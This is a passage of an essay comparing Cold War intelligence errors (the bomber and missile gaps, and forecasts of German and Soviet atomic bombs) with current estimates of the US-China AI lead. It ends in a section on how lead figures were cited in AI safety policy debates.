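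Insiders may still get early warning of a change. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), JS Denain of Epoch AI suggested that staff might watch their "compute multipliers", the factors by which new methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Such gains appear in a company's experiments well before they reach a product, so staff who saw a sudden rise would know that their lead was about to grow. Denain did not think that people at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything specific that should make them far more alarmed than outsiders. Lambert had the impression that they were more alarmed anyway, and wondered how much of this came from evidence and how much from the companies' culture. The same doubt applies to what people at these companies say about China.

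Americans can learn something about Chinese developers indirectly, from published papers, downloadable models and job advertisements. Anthropic can also count suspicious requests to Claude. None of this evidence shows how good an unfinished model is.

People inside the Chinese companies know whether a stronger model is ready but unreleased, and they occasionally tell reporters. The sources who told Reuters about Z.ai's delays in November 2026 also said the company had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, as The Business Times reported. Z.ai was therefore not holding back a finished GLM-5.5. Someone relying on release dates would have known only that Z.ai had released GLM-5.4 that week, not whether a much stronger model was ready.

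## The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s, many officials in Washington believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers, and from 1957 they believed the same about missiles. Both beliefs were wrong, and the second took almost four years to correct. Nobody can properly check an estimate of a rival's strength while the rival keeps it secret, but these two Cold War estimates can now be checked because the US government has declassified the forecasts and historians know roughly what the Soviet Union had.

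### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force showed its new jet bomber, the M-4 or "Bison", at an air display in Moscow. By the usual account, ten Bisons flew past the stands, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers thought they had seen 28. American analysts used the display to estimate the pace of production. The projection most often quoted is 800 bombers by 1960.

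The U-2, an American spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956. By one account, its pictures at first made the overestimate worse. They showed Bison bombers at a single airbase, and analysts scaled up that count to cover the other bases, not knowing that the whole fleet was at that one. Later flights failed to find the additional bombers, and by 1960 they had shown that there was no bomber gap.

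The Soviet Union built 125 Bisons in all, including two prototypes. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from February 1960, gave the American agencies' estimate of the whole Soviet heavy bomber force, including turboprops, as 135 aircraft for the middle of that year, about a sixth of 800. The Bison also fell well short of its intended range and could not properly attack the most valuable targets in the United States, so Soviet planners had little reason to build hundreds of them even if their factories could. The US Air Force had meanwhile expanded its fleet to a peak of more than 2,500 bombers.

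The Air Force went on giving higher figures than the other agencies. In its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA expected the Soviet heavy bomber force to shrink from 150 to about 100 by 1966, while the Air Force expected 200.

### Sputnik and the 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from the same test range. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of experts advising President Eisenhower, delivered a secret report on how the country could survive a nuclear attack. The press was soon discussing the report, which exaggerated Soviet missile strength.

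The government's own forecasts came in National Intelligence Estimates, which were joint judgements by the CIA and the intelligence branches of the State Department and the armed services. Agencies that disagreed recorded their dissents in footnotes. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), written two months after Sputnik, the agencies thought the Soviet effort might be on a "crash" basis. They expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could then have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after them. The agencies had previously expected the first missiles in 1960 or 1961, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

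The agencies had chosen 500 missiles as their definition of a "substantial" capability, not as a prediction of what the Soviet Union would build. They defined a "first" capability as ten missiles, and called both definitions arbitrary. In August 1958 they repeated the 500 in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), for 1961 or at the latest 1962. A footnote explained that the number measured Soviet capacity to produce missiles, not probable stockpiles. CIA (1958) gave this warning again in a review that November.

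Few people outside the agencies could read the footnotes. Even a careful reader might have mistaken the figure of 500 for a forecast, because the agencies also wrote that Soviet planners wanted a sizeable force as soon as practicable. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

### Forecasts for the middle of 1961

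From 1960 the agencies predicted how many missiles the Soviet Union would actually have on launchers, and they disagreed. The table lists their figures for mid-1961.

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | State Department | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 possible | no separate figure | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| August 1958 | up to 500 possible | no separate figure | no separate figure | no separate figure |
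| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | near 200 | near 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 150 to 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | 75 to 125 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 50 | 10 to 25 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row comes from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975) that drew on the agency's analysis of the whole Soviet programme during the 1960s. The State Department has published a later estimate that agrees, in which deployment of the SS-6, the first type of Soviet ICBM, was limited to four launchers at one site.

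In February 1960, even the lowest forecast was 35 times the actual figure of four, for a date less than a year and a half away. By September 1961 the agencies had satellite photographs and were estimating the current number, but even the bottom of their range was still above four.

The error looks smaller when measured in time. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, and the American estimate for mid-1964 was 205 to 235, including those at the test range. The force the agencies had expected for mid-1961 therefore arrived about two and a half to three years late.

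### Forecasting without having seen a missile site

In early 1960 the agencies had evidence of missile tests but none of deployment. In February, Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the question, reported that nobody had identified an operational launch site. His part of the agency had only the equivalent of ten to twelve full-time analysts working on deployment. He thought that doubling or tripling that number would hardly speed up the work, because the analysts lacked evidence.

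The agencies based their estimates on what Soviet factories could produce. Parkinson and Potter report that the low end of the February 1960 range corresponded to the output of one missile plant and the high end to that of two. The difference of 60 launchers therefore reflected uncertainty about the number of plants. The range did not include the possibility that the Soviet Union would build almost no missiles for deployment.

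The agencies also calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. A simplified version of such a calculation is

chance that a base survives = (1 − r × d)ⁿ

where r is the chance that a missile works, d is the chance that a working missile destroys its target, and n is the number fired at the base. Suppose the attacker wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 30 bases. If r is 65 per cent and d is 90, three missiles per base are enough, or 90 in all. If r is 40 per cent and d is 60, each base takes nine missiles and the total is 270. (The agencies' own range for reliability in 1961 was 40 to 65 per cent. The other numbers are invented.)

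An attacker needs fewer missiles when each one is better, so small changes in the assumptions greatly change the number calculated. By August 1960 the agencies had conceded in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that the results varied too much to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals. A deeper weakness is that the calculation assumes Soviet planners wanted to destroy those bases with the missile they had.

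Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the high figures. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in papers that year. The claim was more credible then than it looks now, because the agencies had observed in 1957 that such Soviet announcements had generally reflected real performance, and the TASS announcement about the missile test had been true.

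Counts of Soviet test flights corrected one part of the estimates before satellite photographs were available. A panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland, of Hughes Aircraft, had expected the Soviet Union to make 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. When the panel met again in August 1959, it counted only 15. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate", and the agencies dropped the idea of a crash effort. But they still assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing.

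Analysts underrated the possibility that the Soviet Union would decide the SS-6 was not worth building in quantity, as they had with the Bison. This was their central mistake, but a reasonable one, because the missile worked well and tests continued. However, it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and burned a supercooled fuel that crews could not leave in it for long. It was better suited to launching spacecraft than to serving as a weapon. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and to develop a smaller successor.

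The same agencies did much better with shorter-range missiles, which the Soviet Union really was building on a large scale. In February 1960 they forecast that it would have 250 launchers in mid-1961 for the two types that could reach Europe but not America. The estimate of September 1961, based on much better evidence, was 250 to 300.

### The same evidence, read differently

The Air Force attributed the lack of known launch sites to gaps in American intelligence, since U-2s had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union and could have missed missiles there. The other agencies thought Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed certain, but the Air Force thought they wanted "decisive military superiority", which implied a larger force.

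In August 1960 the Army argued that the absence of expected signs of Soviet missiles should count as evidence, and that dismissing it as insufficient led its colleagues to "unrealistic over-estimation". Some CIA analysts had the same worry. Inlow calculated that a force of about 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. U-2s could easily miss a launch site, but it was harder to explain how every sign of such an effort could have gone unnoticed.

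In the spring of 1960 a joint working group checked about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites. It confirmed one, the known test range at Tyuratam. It rated none of the others probable and four possible, left twelve undetermined, and rated the rest doubtful or negative. The Air Force, whose list of suspected sites had prompted the check, raised its forecast later that year.

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, completed in June 1961, provides the clearest comparison. Most agencies saw reasonably good evidence for two to four missile complexes beyond the test range. The Air Force saw such evidence for 10 to 15, while the Army and Navy called even the evidence for two to four "tenuous".

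The majority's June forecast of 50 to 100 launchers also assumed 10 to 15 complexes, because it allowed for those the agencies had probably missed. This implies five to seven launchers per complex. If the majority had counted only the two to four complexes for which it had evidence, it would have forecast 10 to 27 launchers, almost exactly the range it adopted three months later. Some allowance was sensible, but this one multiplied the estimate by about four.

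Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. This fits the Air Force best, since it operated the American bombers and land-based missiles and stood to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet threat. The Navy's interest is less clear, because a low estimate weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget, but a high one would have been an argument for the Navy's Polaris submarines, which were harder to hit than airbases.

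Budget interests can explain why the agencies' forecasts differed, but not why they were all too high. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its August 1960 forecast was nearly 40 times the true number. The Army and Navy ended up closest to the true number, though in February 1960 they too had accepted a figure near 140.

### What corrected the error

The first consequence of the dispute was that the United States lost its best source, U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. The flight's main targets included suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and Parkinson and Potter believe it would have identified launch facilities at both. The government ended the flights, and the estimate it issued three months later was the most divided of the series.

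New evidence then came from three sources. In August 1960 a satellite of the secret Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In October a missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The analysts took months to work out that it was a new type, the SS-7, which suggested that the Soviet Union was already moving on from the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme that barely existed.

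None of this evidence was enough by itself. Penkovsky was a single source, and he also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. The first satellite pictures were less sharp than the U-2's and did not show directly whether missiles were deployed. The June 1961 estimate, made ten months after those pictures, still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100.

The decisive photographs came that summer and showed missile complexes under construction that looked much like installations at the test range. Analysts now knew what to look for, and they could also rule out many suspected places. The agencies judged in CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dated 21 September, that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. They cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers and expected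 little growth for some months.

The correction came three years and nine months after the estimate of December 1957, and 13 months after the first usable satellite film. The new forecasts were far more accurate. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and it had 91. The Air Force dissented again, forecasting 250.

### The Senate, the newspapers and the 1960 election

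Eisenhower's opponents had been using the gap against him since Sputnik. In August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy spoke of the steps needed to close it. In October 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing classified intelligence, wrote that the Soviet Union could have as many as 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 for the United States. Four months later the Air Force's own forecast was 800 missiles, just over half Alsop's figure. Eisenhower did not publish his reasons for doubt, because that would have exposed the U-2 flights.

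The agencies moved from stating what the Soviet Union could build to predicting what it would build. This was a better method, but critics suspected that the administration had removed the gap by redefining it. Thomas Gates, McElroy's successor, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, and explained that the agencies now considered Soviet intentions in their estimates. A week later two Senate committees under Lyndon Johnson asked Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat had changed, and by how much. Dulles answered that the agency also had more evidence than before.

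Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign. In a television interview in October 1960 he said that the Soviet Union had "made the great breakthrough in space and in missiles", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The association judges that he consistently misdescribed the trend.

Alsop also reported the correction. On 25 September 1961, four days after the new estimate, he wrote in The Washington Post that the government had cut its maximum figure for Soviet missiles from about 200 to well under 50.

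### What Kennedy knew

In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. Kennedy then said at a press conference that it would be "premature" to reach a judgement. Richard Reeves, a biographer of Kennedy, accuses him of lying. In *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Reeves says that CIA briefers had told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap, and that Eisenhower had told him again the day before the inauguration.

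The declassified record supports only part of this. Dulles briefed Kennedy for about two hours on 23 July 1960 on subjects that included Soviet missiles. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, concludes from Dulles's letter to Eisenhower that Kennedy was not ignorant of the intelligence after that date. But when Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. By this account, Dulles declined to compare the two countries' forces, which he would have had to do to show whether there was a gap.

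Dulles also could not have used the CIA's figures to show that no gap was coming. The estimate then in force predicted 140 to 200 Soviet launchers within a year, and the next one, nine days later, barely changed the CIA's figure. Day argues that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force until late 1961, when satellites gave definitive proof.

By February 1961 Kennedy had less excuse, because McNamara had looked at satellite photographs himself and found no sign of the large SS-6 launchers. Yet the CIA did not lower its official forecast until that spring, so Kennedy's answer, "premature", was evasive but not clearly false. The charge that he exaggerated is much easier to support, because he had campaigned on a disputed forecast as if it were a fact.

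As a senator calling for more defence spending, Kennedy said that if the country had to err in an age of uncertainty, he wanted it to "err on the side of security", as quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The preference was understandable, since the first Soviet atomic bomb came earlier than most American estimates had predicted. But overestimating Soviet strength also had harmful consequences.

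### Whether the estimates drove the build-up

Within months of taking office, Kennedy obtained two supplementary appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* argues that fear of the gap helped Kennedy win the election and reverse Eisenhower's policy of restraint, and that his administration kept the myth alive. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said, "We were building things we didn't need to build," after praising satellite photography for showing how wrong the guesses had been.

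The timing counts against a simple version of this argument. If the estimates had determined the size of the American force, the government should have cut its plans after September 1961. The United States already had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, but it went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That number might have looked proportionate to the Air Force's June 1961 forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 launchers by 1966, but it was far more than the CIA's forecasts justified.

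Pressure from the armed services partly explains the build-up. According to the military writer Gresham, the Strategic Air Command had asked for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country built, and 1,000 could seem moderate by comparison. Planners could also point out that a threat remained after the September estimate. The agencies still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. The high estimates probably made the build-up easier to start, but they cannot explain why it continued.

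The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* records that the estimates of the following decade underestimated Soviet ICBM deployment by about as many launchers as the earlier ones had overestimated it. The percentage error was far smaller because the Soviet force had grown so much. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter of the University of Chicago argued that the CIA's forecasts of Soviet missiles had been consistently too low. The campaign that followed led the government to appoint a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, to write a competing estimate.

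## Estimates of rival atomic bombs, 1942 to 1949

Before American officials misjudged Soviet bombers and missiles, they overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb and underestimated the Soviet Union's. In June 1942 leading American scientists feared that Germany was a year ahead of them, just as Germany was deciding not to build a bomb. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the CIA still expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953.

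### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. By 1939 he feared that Germany would get a bomb first, and that August he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on one. The fear was reasonable, because German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom and had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. Later, after the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a crucial ingredient for a uranium reactor, the Germans repaired it, according to HistoryNet.

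Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb laboratory at the University of Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and might have started earlier. Compton also wanted a faster American programme, and the fear was a good argument for one, though Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine.

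That same month the German leadership decided against building a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the materials and workers. The Germans also thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. They were right about the time, since the United States tested its first bomb three years later, in July 1945, but they had misjudged the American program, just as the Americans had misjudged theirs.

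Germany kept up a small research programme on reactors. Its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was still trying to complete a reactor when the war ended, whereas the Americans had achieved a chain reaction in December 1942. In the terms used for AI models, Germany's backward-looking gap in May 1945 was at least 29 months.

The Allies learned this gradually. British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no progress. It based this on how easily it could follow Heisenberg's movements and on the lack of any sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would take. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, did not accept this as final. He replied in January 1944 that the evidence was "indirect and negative", and that someone first had to explain away repeated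 reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.

Firmer evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured papers, interviews and tests of river water that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have accepted this until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their equipment the following spring.

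### What changed when the race turned out to be imaginary

Very little changed inside the Manhattan Project. The only scientist to resign was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined to deter Hitler. He left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he gives several reasons why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right, others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

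Rotblat also recalls Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. If so, Groves, who headed the project, already had another reason to continue it while he was still telling the British that a German bomb could not be ruled out. But the account rests on Rotblat's memory alone and became public only four decades later. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, adds that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the usual story of a resignation on principle.

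Security rules made it harder for the news to affect anyone else. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no atomic bombs of its own.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

The United States was now the only country with the bomb, and people disagreed widely about how long that would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of America's wartime science, expected three to five years, as did many other scientists. President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

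| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Error (actual date: August 1949) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, Conant and other scientists | around 1945 | 1948 to 1950 | none |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | about 1955 | 6 years late |
| Groves, to a Senate committee | late 1945 | 1965 or later | at least 15 years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years late |
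| British intelligence | July 1948 | by January 1951 | up to 16 months late |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953 | almost 4 years late |

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains the spread by the two judgements each forecast combined: how hard it was to make a bomb and how capable the Soviet Union was. Groves knew more than anyone about making a bomb, but his forecasts were among the worst. He had seen the enormous industrial effort behind the American bomb and did not believe Soviet industry could repeat it. Time's *Science* reports that he told the senators it would take 20 to 60 years. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union, scoffed at this and thought three years might be enough.

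The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate over time. Its analysts first estimated 1950 to 1953, and by December 1947 they doubted that there would be a bomb before 1953. According to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they told Truman in July 1948 that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" but mid-1953 most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 14 months later.

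The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, filters on an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific. On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, handed Truman a report on the contamination, according to Burr (2019). CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause. Yet on 20 September the agency's analysts, in a memorandum reprinted by the CIA (1994), still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. They also thought that the Soviet Union was probably still designing or building the reactors to produce material for bombs. Five weeks later, in CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), they inferred from the explosion that at least one such reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

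The analysts had some excuse for ignoring the dust, if they knew of it at all, because the detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. Hillenkoetter had less excuse for telling a congressional committee in October that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". According to Burr (2009), the committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 forecast. "A few months" roughly fits the earliest date the agency had considered possible, which was ten months after the actual test, but not the date it had thought most likely.

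### Why the CIA was four years out

The analysts could not observe the Soviet programme directly, so they estimated its progress from its supply of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Western governments had also bought up foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment. Steury (*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005) thinks the analysts' faith in these restrictions probably explains why they moved their predicted date for a Soviet bomb towards 1953. They took their figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys, which did not include the Urals deposits that the Soviet Union was mining by 1946.

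The analysts had evidence that their figures were wrong. From December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Such calcium can separate uranium metal from ore, and it had no other plausible use in such quantities. The plant shipped 30 tons a month, roughly a hundred times total American production and enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts believed Soviet mines could support far less than that. They trusted their estimates of the uranium supply and concluded that the programme must be going badly. But even by those estimates, the known Soviet uranium would have lasted more than three years at that rate, longer than the Americans took to get from their first reactor to a bomb.

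Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable. I think that was the better half of their method. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had, at best, one small reactor like the American one of December 1942, a lag of four and a half years. A constant lag would have put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950, less than five months after the true date. But the analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" because they expected a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviet project. Their preferred date of mid-1953 implied that the lag would grow to eight years, but it shrank to four years and one month. They had measured the lag in 1947 quite well but misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would move from there.

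Espionage helped the Soviet Union move so fast. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project, and Burr estimates that this saved the Soviet programme a year or two. As late as July 1950, the CIA's analysts thought the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its spies. If Burr's estimate is right, this mistake accounts for a quarter to a half of the error in the CIA's preferred date. Soviet scientists also had help from captured or recruited German specialists and from the official American history of the bomb, published in 1945, and they knew that a bomb would work.

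Divisions within the CIA further weakened its forecast. Its spies collected the reports from Bitterfeld, but its analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, who may have been more comfortable with geological data than with informers' reports. The office responsible for the forecast wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. British intelligence relied on the same reasoning about uranium, so its forecast, though better, was not an independent check.

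### Belfield's warning about imaginary races

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people who work on AI. Szilard in the 1940s and Daniel Ellsberg in the 1950s were clever and well-meaning, and both believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy. Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, helped to plan for a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. Both men supported a "sprint", a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American national income in its peak year. In both cases the enemy had decided not to sprint. Belfield concludes that the main effect was that dangerous weapons arrived earlier, by perhaps a decade for the bomb and five years for the ICBM, and fears that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China.

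The dates are counterfactual guesses, and the one for missiles is especially doubtful because the United States kept building them after the gap had vanished. The historical core of the argument is sound, however, and Belfield gives another example, in which the Soviet Union made the mistake. In the 1970s it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons. President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969.

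One of two good objections from readers was that the essay judged the scientists in hindsight. They argued that in 1939 even a modest chance of Hitler alone having atomic bombs justified a great deal of effort to prevent it. Belfield accepts this and calls the scientists "arguably right" given what they knew then. That defence is strong for 1939 to 1942 but weak for late 1944, when Goudsmit had already reported and almost all the scientists still stayed on the project.

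The other objection was that Belfield had picked two cases that fit the argument and mentioned the Soviet bomb only in passing. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not try to show which error is more common. A version in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also concedes that not all sprints are mistaken.

Anyone who concluded from the German case that rivals are usually further behind than they seem would have badly underestimated the Soviet bomb program. Groves erred in both directions within two years. In January 1944 he would not accept a lack of evidence as proof that Germany had no bomb, and by the end of 1945 he was confident, on very little evidence, that the Soviet Union would need decades to build one.

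The Soviet case strengthens Belfield's argument in another way. The American project, which Szilard had helped to start, built the bomb to beat a rival who was not racing. Its success showed Stalin that a bomb could be built and gave his spies something to copy. This helped to start the race that Szilard had feared, and in 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme of his own.

### Five wrong estimates compared

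The table leaves out the biological weapons, for which Belfield gives no figures, and adds Germany's misjudgement of the United States.

| Case | Estimate | Truth | Direction of error | Main cause | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942 | Possible in 1943, a year before America's | Germany decided against one in 1942 | Rival overrated | Belief that Germany would do what America was doing | British intelligence, then captured papers and scientists |
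| American bomb as seen from Germany, 1942 | Extremely unlikely | Tested in July 1945 | Rival underrated | Belief that the task was too big for anyone | Its use on Japan |
| Soviet bomb, 1948–49 | Mid-1953 | August 1949 | Rival underrated by almost 4 years | Wrong uranium figures, espionage ignored | Radioactive dust from the test |
| Soviet bombers, 1955 | 800 by 1960 | About 135 | Rival overrated sixfold | An air display and assumed factory output | Photographs from spy planes |
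| Soviet ICBMs, early 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 | Rival overrated at least 35-fold | Factory capacity and assumed Soviet aims | Satellite photographs |

Analysts overrated rivals mostly because they misjudged what those rivals wanted, and underrated them because they misjudged what they could do. Among the overrated rivals, Germany could have tried harder to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union could have built many more bombers and missiles, but their leaders preferred to spend the money on other things. These five famous mistakes are a poor sample, because historians write less about estimates that were right. Still, they suggest that anyone estimating a lead should ask separately whether the rival can catch up and whether it is trying to.

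The cases do not show that any one kind of estimator is reliable. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that the Air Force was the only institution to get the date of the Soviet bomb right. That is hard to reconcile with a July 1949 inter-agency assessment in Air Force intelligence's files, which again gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. On missiles the Air Force was usually the furthest from the truth, so any success it had with the bomb may reflect a habit of expecting the worst rather than better judgement.

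### What carries over to AI

Secrecy is a problem for AI estimates too, but mainly for unreleased models. An outsider who sees no sign of a strong unreleased model in Hangzhou or San Francisco cannot tell whether none exists or nobody has looked in the right place. Groves had the same problem with Germany. Many estimators also have a stake in the answer, as Compton and the Air Force did.

Analysts can also still confuse a rival's resources with its results. Counting Soviet factories led them to predict far too many missiles, and counting Soviet uranium led them to predict the bomb far too late. Training compute is also a resource, and for DeepSeek it gave a lag more than three times as long as capability tests did. The uranium case closely resembles the dispute over chips, because the CIA's analysts assumed that export controls were working and allowed too little for supplies they had not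 found. An estimate of China's computing power that left out smuggled and rented chips would repeat that mistake.

The largest difference is that anyone can test a released AI model. CAISI can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers within days, while the CIA had no such access to Soviet reactors. This limits how wrong an estimate can be for released models. The published lags for DeepSeek V4 ran from two to eight months, a wide range but far smaller than an error of four years. Mistakes also come to light sooner. The Americans took over two years to establish that Germany had no bomb, whereas claims that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead were contradicted by test results within a week.

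It is also much harder to tell when a rival has caught up in AI than it was with the atomic bomb. Ord (2022) recommends the bomb as a case study for transformative technologies, partly because people knew from the start that it was important. A bomb test has a clear result, so everyone could agree in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had a bomb. AI models improve gradually and unevenly across skills, so two honest observers can disagree about whether a rival has caught up even when both can examine its model.

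An AI model can also be copied faster than a bomb. Soviet spies obtained secrets of the American bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole the parameters of a leading AI model could run it as soon as enough chips were available. A theft could therefore make an estimate of an AI lead wrong within a week.

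## Lead figures in disputes over AI safety measures, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, politicians and AI companies have often cited the gap with China as a reason not to slow AI down, much as American politicians in the 1950s cited the missile gap as a reason to build more missiles. Few of them gave a number, and fewer gave a source for it. Others have cited the gap with China to argue for regulation, and both sides of the dispute over chip exports have cited it too.

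### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. One objection was that other countries would catch up. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that six months was too short for that, but gave no estimate of the lead. It also argued that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, an argument that does not depend on the size of the lead.

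Opponents of the pause gave no figure for the lead either. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said a pause would "simply benefit China", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google boss Eric Schmidt says pause on artificial intelligence research would ‘benefit’ China*. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, made a similar argument to Fortune (2023). A year later Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years, which is four to six times as long as the pause he had opposed.

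The dispute soon widened from the pause to regulation in general. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that one "peril" of regulation was that it could slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster. The entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called the American position "relatively precarious".

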